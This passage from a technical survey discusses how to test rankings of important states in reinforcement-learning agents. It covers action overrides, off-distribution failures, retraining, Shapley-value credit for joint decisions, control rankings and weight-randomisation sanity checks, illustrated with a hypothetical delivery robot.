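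As one check on the scores, they trained new policies with more weight on the high-scoring states. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, while weights based on the gap between best and average $Q$ gave 46.0%. This is good evidence that SCRIM is useful for training, but weaker evidence about the original policy, because extra practice in a state could help whether or not the old policy's success depended on that state.

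Their other check is a deletion test with small errors. They disturbed the original policy only at the highest-scoring steps and compared the result with disturbing it at the same share of randomly chosen steps. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell.

| | Stacking cubes | Turning a faucet | Inserting a peg | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps disturbed | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
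| Adversary's errors at high-scoring steps | 13 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Adversary's errors at random steps | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Random errors at high-scoring steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The adversary did at least twice as much damage at the high-scoring steps. Each condition had only 100 episodes, so the 7-point gap in cube stacking could be due to chance. But the average gap over the four tasks is 10.5 points, about three times its standard error.

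Random errors within the same limits had almost no effect at the same high-scoring steps. The ranking would therefore have looked worthless if tested only with random errors, even though it appeared to work when tested with the adversary. Ciftci and colleagues take this to mean that SCRIM detects vulnerability to particular errors rather than a general sensitivity to noise.

The test favours SCRIM because it does the damage with the same adversary that SCRIM uses to calculate its scores. The scores also depend on well-trained networks. In every task except hammering, using networks saved halfway through training reduced the damage at high-scoring steps to between 1 and 5 points, which is no better than choosing steps at random.

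A measure of small errors can mislead in two ways. It may give a high score because of an accident that never happens, since real errors may rarely point in the most harmful direction. It can also miss decisions where the danger is a completely wrong choice. For example, it would give the delivery robot's step 4 a score of zero, because no small steering error leads to the stairwell.

### A fresh draw from the policy

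If a policy is stochastic, the experimenter can resample its action to see whether the outcome depended on the recorded one. The recorded action's advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)$, is its expected return minus the expected return of a fresh draw from the policy.

Suppose a less reliable robot takes the stairwell turn at step 4 one time in ten. After a fall, the experimenter restarts the episode at step 4 and lets the policy choose again. Over many restarts, the robot avoids the stairs 90% of the time and delivers the parcel 81% of the time, so the fall was mostly due to an unlucky choice at that step. Letting the policy choose again also ensures that the replacement is an action it might have taken, although the effects of that action can include changes in later decisions.

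With a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, redrawing the action changes nothing. The original robot would choose the safe action at step 4 every time, so no decision in the building would appear to matter. The same problem affects policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, as good policies often do.

### Changing the action, the observation or the world

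All five replacements change what the agent does. An experimenter can also change what it observes, or the environment itself, but these tests have different meanings. At step 4 the experimenter could:

- make the robot turn towards the stairs, to see whether the delivery depends on its choice
- erase the stairwell from its camera image, to see whether its choice depends on seeing the stairs
- board up the stairwell, to see whether the choice still matters when the danger is gone

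A robot that has memorised its route would ignore the edited image and deliver the parcel as usual. Its success wouldn't show that step 4 doesn't matter, because turning the other way there would end the delivery.

Atrey and colleagues divide changes to a game's image into three classes by what else changes along with the pixels. Semantic concepts are the features a person would use to describe the scene, such as "a tunnel through the wall".

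| Class | Does the game state change? | Do the semantic concepts of interest change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

A distortion can produce an image that the game would never show, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how it normally plays. A semantics-preserving change is better for testing an explanation because it keeps the feature in question the same while other things vary. Research on causation calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally changes something else that matters. For example, moving the player to test the effect of being near an enemy also changes the player's distance from everything else.

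Overriding an action avoids impossible images, because the simulator computes what follows by its own rules. The override can still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than the variable being tested. For example, ten random actions meant to test a ranking of positions will also change the agent's speed and use up time.

Editing individual features of a state carries a similar risk. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a policy that uses the humidity, the sunlight and a crop's weight to decide how much to water the crop. Humidity affects the crop's weight, so changing the humidity alone can produce a state that makes no sense. The paper's method also changes the features that depend on the edited one.

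A feature's importance can be measured both by how much the agent's action changes when the feature is edited and by how much its $Q$, or expected return, changes. If the agent has only a few possible actions, a small edit may leave its choice the same even though the feature influences it. $Q$ can reveal that influence, but it can also pick up features that the policy ignores. For instance, pests reduce the harvest, so they affect $Q$ even if they have no effect on how much the policy waters the crop.

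### When the agent ends up somewhere unfamiliar

After an override, the policy may have to continue from an off-distribution state, one it would rarely or never reach on its own. If it then fails, either the replacement action may have done damage that no agent could repair, or the situation may be easy to recover from but this policy never learned how.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how common the second problem is. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, then made each agent take over partway through successful runs by other agents. The takeover states were recoverable, since another agent had gone on to do well from them. In Humanoid, where a two-legged robot has to stay upright, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs and in 81.6% of the runs they took over from other PPO agents.

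The agents had learned to balance in different postures, and many fell while trying to switch from another agent's posture to their own. The problem was much smaller for Ant, a four-legged robot that is harder to tip over. PPO agents controlling Ant failed 3.5% of the time after taking over from each other, compared with about 1% normally. How much off-distribution states matter therefore varies greatly between tasks.

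These experiments involved handovers, but random actions can have the same effect. Grushin and colleagues found that one of their Pong agents became temporarily "confused" after a series of random actions. It sometimes lost a second point after regaining control, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. A deletion test would count both lost points as damage done by the override.

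Editing the environment may be even riskier. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish states that an agent could reach but normally doesn't from states that it could never reach. They created the first kind in Amidar by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions or start from the middle of another player's game, and the second kind by editing the game before it began. Filling in a single line segment brought the agent closer to completing the level but cut its reward by an order of magnitude. After some edits, the agent mostly stood still. Episodes were consistently shorter in the edited games than in those started from reachable states.

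The agent's own value estimates are unreliable in such places. Witty and colleagues found that the estimates were always too high in unfamiliar states. Lan and colleagues found that they were too low in Humanoid agents trained with another algorithm, SAC. When these agents successfully took over from one another, they performed about as well as the agents they replaced, but their average $Q$ was 305, compared with 590 in states from their own runs.

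A failure caused by unfamiliarity does not make a ranking wrong. The robot that can't handle the right-hand corridor does depend on turning left at step 2, but this doesn't show that the corridor is dangerous or that turning left is good judgement. To test whether the corridor or the robot's policy causes the failure, an experimenter can let another competent agent take over after the override. When the original robot takes over in the right-hand corridor, it delivers the parcel 90% of the time, so the other robot's policy causes the failure.

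This problem affects retention tests more than deletion tests, because the agent takes replacement actions for most of the episode. The agent may reach a highlighted state at an unusual speed or angle and fail there, even though the policy's decision in the normal version of that state is correct and important.

### Why not retrain the policy?

Researchers who study image classifiers met the same problem earlier. To test whether an explanation identifies the important pixels, they delete those pixels and check whether the classifier becomes less accurate. But an image with deleted pixels is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, and that alone could make it less accurate.

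Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered images.
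4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The new classifiers were trained on images with blanked pixels, so a drop in their accuracy should mean that the missing pixels contained useful information. One classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal images to 0.5% when the researchers blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. After retraining on images like these, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore happened because the images were unfamiliar, not because information was lost.

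Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were useful. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

The equivalent for a state ranking, retraining the agent with random actions forced on it at the highlighted states, would produce a different policy. Suppose an engineer does this at step 2 with the robot that can't handle the right-hand corridor. Half of its practice runs now go through that corridor, so it learns to drive there. Its success rate returns to 90%, which shows that step 2 doesn't matter for the retrained robot, although it still matters for the original one that the engineer wanted to understand.

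Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR doesn't evaluate the model the explanations came from. This matters less when the goal is to find which pixels contain useful information, since that is partly a fact about the images. But a state ranking is supposed to describe one particular policy, including its gaps, and retraining can remove those gaps. When Lan and colleagues started some of their agents' training runs from states those agents had visited earlier, failures after handovers fell by more than two-thirds in most settings.

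Retraining can still be useful as a second test. If the robot is retrained with random actions at step 4, half its runs will still end in the stairwell, because it can't learn to recover after it has fallen. Comparing the results with and without retraining shows that the task itself makes step 4 important, while step 2 matters only because of what this robot never learned.

### Choosing what to measure

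The choice of outcome can change a ranking as much as the choice of replacement can. Most researchers measure the return. Beechey and Şimşek call this a standard way to formalise outcomes, but note that an agent's behaviour has many other consequences.

The return can be calculated in more than one way. Grushin and colleagues discount later rewards because the agent learned to maximise the discounted return, although they accept that total points may mean more to users in some applications. The undiscounted return is better for someone who wants to know what a delivery depends on, since losing a parcel at step 10 is as bad as losing it at step 4. They also stop counting rewards after 459 steps, when a discount factor of 0.99 has reduced a reward's weight to about 1%, so a mistake whose consequences took longer to appear would look harmless.

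The success rate is easier to understand than the return but leaves out more. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that their method would overlook decisions that matter only for earning more than the pass mark. If the pass mark in a game is 50 points, a decision that raises the score from 60 to 200 doesn't change the success rate.

Both measures can stay level while the agent's behaviour changes substantially. If a random action replaces the original robot's choice at step 2, half of its runs go through the right-hand corridor instead of the left. It still delivers the parcel 90% of the time, so step 2 has no importance when measured by return. But if the right-hand corridor runs through a hospital ward where patients are sleeping, the hospital would care a great deal about that choice, even though the robot's reward doesn't reflect it. Comparing the states the robot visits would reveal the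 change.

Another option is to compare the agent's later actions with those in the original run, but it is usually more informative to compare the situations directly. Comparing actions can mislead in both directions. If the override delays the robot by one step, each turn may count as a mismatch, even though the robot follows the same route and delivers the parcel. A robot at the bottom of the stairwell might keep trying to drive forward, as it would have done in the corridor, so its actions would match well even though the delivery failed. The policy hasn't changed, so apart from chance, the agent's later actions differ only because its situation or memory is different.

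To compare visited states, the experimenter must decide which differences count. A changed clock on the wall would count as a change in behaviour if the experimenter compared pixels, but not if they compared the corridors visited. Runs also diverge by chance, so the experimenter still needs unaltered runs for comparison.

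## What if several decisions matter together?

A random action at step 4 lowers the delivery robot's success rate by 45 percentage points, and a random action at step 8 lowers it by 30. Random actions at both steps lower it by 60 points rather than 75, because a robot that has fallen down the stairwell never reaches step 8. This overlap does little harm, since an experimenter can still detect the effect of each step by testing it alone. In other cases, testing single steps can miss decisive choices or attribute the same failure to each of several steps.

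### When a backup hides a decision

Suppose another building has no fatal turns, but the robot's battery can't last the whole route without recharging. The robot passes one charger at step 3 and another at step 6. Its policy stops at both, although one charge is enough. The replacement action is to drive past the charger.

| Chargers where the policy keeps control | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
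| Only step 3 | 90% |
| Only step 6 | 90% |
| Neither | 0% |

Overriding either step alone changes nothing, so a ranking based on single-step tests would put both chargers at the bottom with the harmless steps. A correct $Q$ would not help, because it is defined with the policy choosing every action after the replaced one. The causal score from McNamee and Chockler would also be zero at both steps, and they suggest looking for important combinations of decisions in future work.

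The mutant runs used for fault localisation do better here, because they override other states at the same time. If each charger has a 20% chance of being skipped, the robot fails in 28% of the runs where it skips the first one and in 10% of the other runs. The method can detect this difference, though the difference would be smaller if there were a third charger.

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same problem in voting. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won 6–5 with one won 11–0. In the first, the result depends on each of the winner's six votes. In the second, changing any one vote makes no difference, yet the votes together decided the election. Their solution is to count the smallest number of other changes, $N$, that would make a vote decisive, and give that vote a responsibility of

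$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides first. Each charging decision has a responsibility of 1/2. This measure detects backups, but it doesn't show how many deliveries depend on them.

A backup can also be invisible in the recording. Suppose the policy uses the second charger only when the battery is low. In a normal run, the robot charges at step 3 and drives past the second charger at step 6. If the experimenter makes it skip the first charger, it stops at the second and still delivers the parcel. But if the experimenter also forces its later actions to match the recording, it drives past the second charger and the battery runs out.

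*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines both kinds of effect, one that lets later actions change and one that holds them fixed. For the robot, the effect is zero when later actions can change, because the policy has a backup. It is large when they are held fixed, because the delivery depended on the first charge, given what the robot did afterwards.

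They also divide an action's total effect between later decisions and changes in the environment. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant fail to save a patient with sepsis. A different treatment at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have responded afterwards, and the rest from the treatment's direct influence on the patient's condition.

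### When good and bad decisions cancel

Testing decisions together can hide their effects, because a good choice and a bad one can cancel out, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge for StateMask. Its mask can randomise both without changing the return, and so mark both as unimportant. Randomising them separately would reveal both effects.

They also tried training the mask to maximise the return. This should preserve the good choice but randomise the bad one, so the bad choice would still look unimportant. On poorly trained agents, this version had lower fidelity scores than the original.

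### When every mistake looks fully responsible

The charger example has a counterpart in runs that fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step that caused a language-model agent to fail, for example by issuing a refund against the rules. The tool restarts a failed run many times from a chosen step, lets the model choose again and continue to the end each time, and measures how often the run still fails.

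In one of Shah's synthetic test cases, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. A third step has no effect. Whenever the tool redraws one of the two relevant steps, that step goes wrong with probability 0.3.

This case has the same structure as the two chargers, since one correct decision is enough for the run to succeed. If both decisions were correct, changing only one of them doesn't affect the outcome, but if both were mistakes, correcting either one prevents the failure.

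If the experimenter redraws one step while the other stays wrong, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing only the other step has the same effect, so the two effects add up to 1.4. But redrawing both lowers the probability only from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91, so adding the single-step effects counts some of the effect twice.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this. For decision $i$ out of $n$, it is

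$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of decisions, $S$ is a subset that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the outcome when the experimenter keeps the decisions in $S$ as recorded and replaces the rest. The formula gives the average change in the outcome when $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the decisions can be added back one at a time. Beechey and Şimşek use the same formula to credit the features of a state.

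In Shah's example, $v$ is the probability of failure. With both steps redrawn it is 0.09, with one held wrong it is 0.3, and with both held wrong it is 1. A step therefore adds 0.21 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455$$

The two values add up to 0.91, as they should. The opposite case, where either mistake alone ruins the run, shows why the average is needed.

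| | Fails only if both steps go wrong | Fails if either step goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of redrawing one step while the other stays wrong | 0.70 | 0 |
| Effect of redrawing one step when the other is also redrawn | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Effect of redrawing both | 0.91 | 0.49 |

In the right-hand column, correcting only one mistake achieves nothing because the other still causes a failure. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the decisive error in the work of several language-model agents. When no single correction is enough, it chooses the error whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if failure is measured by degree, but if the only outcomes are pass and fail, either correction alone would score zero here.

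*AgentEval* (2026) reports that 28% of its attempts to identify a root cause were wrong, and that 41% of those errors involved independent earlier failures converging on one step.

For two decisions, each decision's Shapley value is the average of its deletion and retention test results. Keeping the policy at the original robot's step 4 raises success by 30 points if step 8 is random and by 45 if the policy also controls step 8, so step 4's Shapley value is 37.5 points. Step 8's is 22.5, and the two values add up to the full 60 points. In the building with the chargers, each charging decision gets 45 points, although deleting either one alone gives a result of zero.

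### How good are Shah's estimates?

Shah's tool estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the steps. It gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about zero for the third, close to the correct values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0.

The paper also reports that the estimates added up to 0.909, compared with the correct 0.91. The total can be right even if the method divides the credit badly, because when an estimator adds steps back one at a time, the changes along each order always add up to the difference between the start and the end. The two rounded estimates add up to 0.89, so the irrelevant third step must have received between 0.01 and 0.03.

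*Causal Agent Replay* is a short, single-author paper that tests its tool only on synthetic cases with planted answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that there were only two such cases and that the paper doesn't report how often its replays reproduced the recorded actions. The example is good evidence that the arithmetic works when the steps are simple and the experimenter can redraw them separately, but much weaker evidence that the tool finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

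### When redrawing one step redraws the rest

Another problem in real runs is that changing the choice at one step leads to new choices at every later step. The less reliable robot has a one-in-ten chance of falling at step 4. After a run where it falls, restarting from step 4 leads to a delivery 81% of the time. Restarting from step 1, 2 or 3 gives the same rate, because the robot reaches the stairwell again and usually avoids it. All four steps therefore appear equally important, although only the choice at step 4 caused the fall.

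Shah's remedy is to pick the latest step whose effect has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. At step 5 the robot is already at the bottom of the stairs and a new choice can't save the delivery, so the rule correctly picks step 4. The rule also found the right step in a synthetic case with a single decisive step in the middle.

The rule works less well when several mistakes jointly cause a failure. In the example with two mistakes, redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first step's effect is 0.91. Redrawing the second step leaves the first one wrong and has an effect of 0.70. The rule picks the second step, even though the two mistakes contributed equally. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as finding the *earliest* responsible step, which would favour the first mistake but would also miss that the failure needed both.

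The answer can also depend on the number of runs. Suppose a robot takes a dead-end corridor at step 3, and a fresh draw at step 6 has a 5% chance of making it turn back in time. With 20 runs, the experimenter would expect one rescue, which is too few to rule out a true rescue rate of zero. With 200 runs, there would be about ten, which is enough. An experimenter applying the rule would then attribute the failure to step 6 instead of step 3, even though the failure is the same. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this.

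With too few runs, the rule may have nothing to pick. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, replayed 172 decisions by a language-model agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. For each decision, Zhang tested the recorded action and four alternatives in two batches, with 16 runs per action in each batch, for a total of 27,520 runs. In the second batch, the uncertainty range for the effect excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 decisions.

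Rescuing a failed run by intervening at one step is also weak evidence that the step mattered more than others. In 30 failed runs, Zhang used a score to choose where to intervene and earlier trials to choose a better action there. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the recorded action. But the gain over intervening in the same way at randomly chosen steps was only 3.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

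Luck in the environment can also make the rule give the wrong answer. If the original robot slips at step 9, restarting there will usually save the delivery because the robot probably won't slip again. The rule would then attribute the failure to the robot's choice at step 9 or later, even though every action there is equally safe.

### Keeping luck out of the comparison

The experimenter can avoid this error by rerunning the recorded action too, as Zhang does, instead of comparing new runs with the original failure. Repeating the recorded action at step 9 also gives the robot another chance to stay upright, so the choice of action has no apparent effect.

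This also solves the problem of irrelevant early steps. The less reliable robot makes its delivery 81% of the time whether it repeats its recorded action at step 2 or chooses again. At step 4, repeating the recorded action always ends in a fall.

However, the comparison still doesn't treat joint mistakes equally. In Shah's example, it gives the first step an effect of 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 and the second an effect of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. These add up to the right total, but the second step gets more credit only because it comes later.

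A Shapley calculation removes the later mistake's advantage by also redrawing the first mistake while holding the second fixed. This is easy in a synthetic example but can be impossible in a real run, because if a different first choice leads the robot into another corridor, its recorded second action may no longer make sense.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) handles this by reusing parts of the recorded run. If the agent is still in the recorded state and the experimenter isn't replacing that step, the method reuses the recorded action. If the agent takes the recorded action in the recorded state, the method also reuses the recorded result. Otherwise, it draws new ones. Suppose a different action at step 2 takes the robot through another corridor, but the robot returns to its recorded state at step 3. It then repeats its recorded mistake at step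 4, so step 2 gets no credit for a lucky second attempt.

This works well in a grid world, where an agent can return to exactly the same state, but a language model's history usually stays different after one message changes. Using the same random numbers in both runs can also control for luck, but Shah notes that this is difficult once the model's contexts diverge.

Even repeating the same run from a saved state can require restoring the position in the sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. With a 20% tool failure rate, 20 of 24 restored runs differed from the original because the saved state didn't include that position. When they restored it too, all 24 matched.

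### Shapley values don't always give a useful ranking

Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for a 13-step run of DoorKey, a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With random actions as the baseline, nearly every step received the same credit, although the values declined after the door opened. Near-equal values make sense because one wrong action can spoil the whole sequence, but they give an engineer little help in choosing which steps to inspect.

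Comparing the agent with a policy that could navigate but ignored walls changed the result. The steps after the door got almost no credit, because that policy could handle them too. Picking up the key, opening the door and the other steps that policy couldn't reproduce each got an equal share of the credit.

Long chains of decisions are also hard to measure. If success requires every action to be right, almost any run with several random replacements will fail. Li and colleagues found that this made their estimates noisier as the chain grew longer.

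### Testing groups of states

A simpler check is to override several decisions together and compare the loss with the sum of their separate losses. Overriding the decisions at both chargers causes a loss of 90 points, while overriding either one alone causes none, so each charger serves as a backup for the other. The effects of the stairwell and ramp decisions overlap, because overriding both causes a loss of 60 points, less than the 75 points their separate losses add up to.

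However, testing sets of decisions can produce too many answers. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, examined definitions of cause that allow a set of actions to count as one cause. In most of the card games they simulated, which had 12 actions each, they found at least 13 causes.

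They also discuss a puzzle that shows how holding other decisions fixed can mislead. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Without the antidote, the person would have survived anyway. But if we remove the antidote and leave the poison in the coffee, the person dies, so the antidote seems to have saved a life.

Levin and Chockler use random overrides to find groups of states worth testing. They argue that a single state is unlikely to matter much in a complex environment, and that several states may have a large effect together. Their method works as follows:

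1. Run many episodes with randomly chosen states overridden, using "repeat the previous action" as the replacement.
2. In one batch, override most states and record which ones were left to the policy when the agent succeeded. In another, override only a few and record which ones they were when it failed.
3. Give each state a score in each recorded set, based on the reward, and reduce the weight of states that appear often.
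4. Use principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding things that vary together, to group the states.
5. Let the policy control one group at a time, override everything else, and rank the groups by the reward earned.

This could find the two chargers, because every set of overrides that drains the battery includes both. A weakness is that the last step tests each group alone. In DoorKey, if one group contained the decisions needed to get the key and another contained those needed to open the door, neither group would earn any reward by itself.

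Among the environments Levin and Chockler explored, the method worked best in Bowling and Krull. In many other Atari games, it beat fault localisation or visit frequency but not both. Levin and Chockler infer from Krull that some states matter collectively even though they are neither especially common nor individually important. This is plausible, but they did not compare overriding a whole group with overriding its members one at a time. The method might also have done well because its groups included individually important states that fault localisation had missed.

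### What the tests cost

The number of combinations grows so quickly that testing them all is feasible only for short episodes. The table assumes 100 runs per test, except for the sampled Shapley values, which use 100 random orders and 10 runs for each combination along the way.

| Test | Runs for 10 steps | Runs for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step alone | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Every pair | 4,500 | 1,990,000 |
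| Ten chosen groups | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 11,000 | 201,000 |
| Every combination | 102,400 | about 10⁶² |

Li and colleagues reduce the computation needed to estimate Shapley values by using each simulated combination to update the estimates for every step. They still used 4,096 sampled combinations for the 13-step DoorKey run, which has 8,192 possible combinations.

Testing ten groups takes few runs only if the experimenter already knows which groups to test. Levin and Chockler's search also requires running two batches of random overrides. If each batch contains 1,000 sets and each set is run for five episodes, the experimenter needs 10,000 runs before the method ranks any groups.

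Testing combinations of only the highest-ranked steps saves runs, but it would miss both chargers, because a ranking based on single-step tests would put them at the bottom. A retention test would reveal the omission in 100 runs. If the policy keeps control only at the highlighted steps and the robot drives past both chargers, the battery runs out and every delivery fails.

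## Which comparisons and how many runs make the result trustworthy?

Most tests of a ranking produce modest effects, such as a success rate that falls from 60% to 50%. The policy might depend on the highlighted states, but overriding its actions in almost any states might have done as much damage, or the runs might have been unlucky. Experimenters need control rankings to rule out general damage and enough runs to rule out bad luck.

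### Control rankings

A random ranking shows how much damage the override does when the steps are picked by chance. The number of overridden steps and their spacing should match those of the tested ranking, because a car may recover between ten random actions scattered through an episode but can leave the road after ten in a row. *RICE* (2024), which proposes a variant of StateMask, adds such a control to StateMask's fidelity test by treating a randomly chosen visited state as the critical one.

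A single random ranking might hit the important states by luck, so it is better to draw many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for comparing a trained network with randomised ones, and it works for rankings too. If $B$ is the number of random rankings, the p-value (the probability of doing this well by luck) is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random rankings that do at least as much damage}}{B+1}$$

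The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), which is 0.048 for 20 random rankings and about 0.01 for 100.

The delivery robot's ten steps form only 45 pairs, so an experimenter can test them all. The pair the ranking highlights, steps 4 and 8, does the most damage, which gives a p-value of 1/45, or 0.022. A ranking that highlights only one step can't get a p-value below 1/10, even if it picks the right one, so it is hard to distinguish a good ranking from a lucky guess in a short episode.

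A ranking by position, such as one that highlights the last steps of every episode, tests whether timing explains the result. If using it lowers performance as much as using the method's own ranking, the method's ranking may reflect only that the final steps matter. A stricter version reuses the step numbers highlighted in other episodes. In the robot's building, this control would tie with the correct ranking because the stairwell always comes at step 4. The ranking would still be right, but step numbers alone would be enough to locate the decisions there. Ranking states by how often the agent visits them is another useful control, especially in retention tests.

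None of these controls show whether a ranking describes this policy or the task in general. Testing that requires a ranking made for a different policy in the same environment. The two robots from earlier differ only in that the second has to turn left at step 2. The table shows their success rates when random actions replace the policy's at each robot's two most important steps.

| Steps overridden | First robot | Second robot |
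|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 (first robot's top two) | 30% | 30% |
| 2 and 4 (second robot's top two) | 45% | 22.5% |

Each robot does worst when the experimenter overrides its actions in the top two states from its own ranking. Overriding the second robot in the first robot's top two states also lowers its success a lot, so the first robot's ranking would seem to fit the second robot if nobody compared the two rankings. If no second agent is available, an earlier saved version of the same agent can serve as the other policy.

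### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation method can produce sensible highlights without using anything the network has learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. Starting at the output layer, they randomised one more layer each time and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the rest unchanged. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned.

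Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Two other methods gave mixed results. After several rounds of randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the classification had changed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps.

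Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for one of these networks, and a viewer could easily have found the map convincing.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the weight test to agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The researchers used 1,000 states from each game and tested five methods that alter parts of the screen and measure how the network's output changes. Most of the maps changed considerably as more layers were randomised. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for game-playing agents, whose maps changed little when the output layer was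 randomised. This is a serious fault, since the output layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Noise Sensitivity adds up changes in the values of all the actions. When the researchers counted only the change in the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

Another method, LIME, seemed to fail on one of three measures of similarity. LIME divides the screen into patches whose edges stay in the same place whatever the network has learned. The measure was picking up those edges, so the failure is probably weak evidence about how much LIME depends on the network.

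Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the agent's decision. They began with a screen of random pixels, uncovered the real screen in order of importance, and measured how quickly the advantage of the agent's chosen action rose. Randomly generated maps scored slightly higher than every method in Frostbite (0.40 against 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87), though it is safer to call these results ties. Some methods beat the random maps after the researchers changed how those methods altered the screen. Nearly all of these methods had passed the weight test, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the highlights are right.

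The same check would work for a state ranking. The experimenter randomises the network's weights, ranks the same recorded states again and compares the two rankings. Reusing the recorded states matters because an agent with random weights would soon end up in different ones.

### Why a method can pass or fail for the wrong reason

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that saliency methods sometimes fail sanity checks because of the task. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld made new tasks by adding a shape to each digit and training one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed on these tasks because it highlighted the correct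 object for each trained network and produced different maps for an untrained one.

The robot's building has the same problem. Suppose the robot's network chooses evenly among actions after its weights are randomised. The best action at step 4 then leads to success 60% of the time, compared with 30% for an average action. At step 8 the figures are 90% and 60%. No other step matters, so a faithful method would still rank steps 4 and 8 at the top. It would appear to fail the weight test because those two steps are decisive for any robot. The second robot is a better test because step 2 matters only as a result of what that robot learned, so step 2 should leave the top of the ranking when the weights are randomised.

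*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports two further problems with the weight test. First, pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A random state ranking would do equally well if the method drew a new one each time. Second, randomising the upper layers can leave much of a network's behaviour intact, partly because in some networks connections carry signals past the randomised layers. A faithful explanation should then stay partly the same. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the weight test but clearly beat several gradient methods when the researchers blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the classifier.

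The weight test is therefore most useful as a warning. If the ranking doesn't change, the experimenter should check whether the task explains why before rejecting the method. If the ranking does change, the experimenter still has to override the policy to learn whether the ranking is right.

A randomised network can also be a much stricter baseline than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test of whether simple classifiers could read the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of BERT, a language model. The classifiers beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT, so BERT's training might have contributed little to the result.

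### Planting the answer

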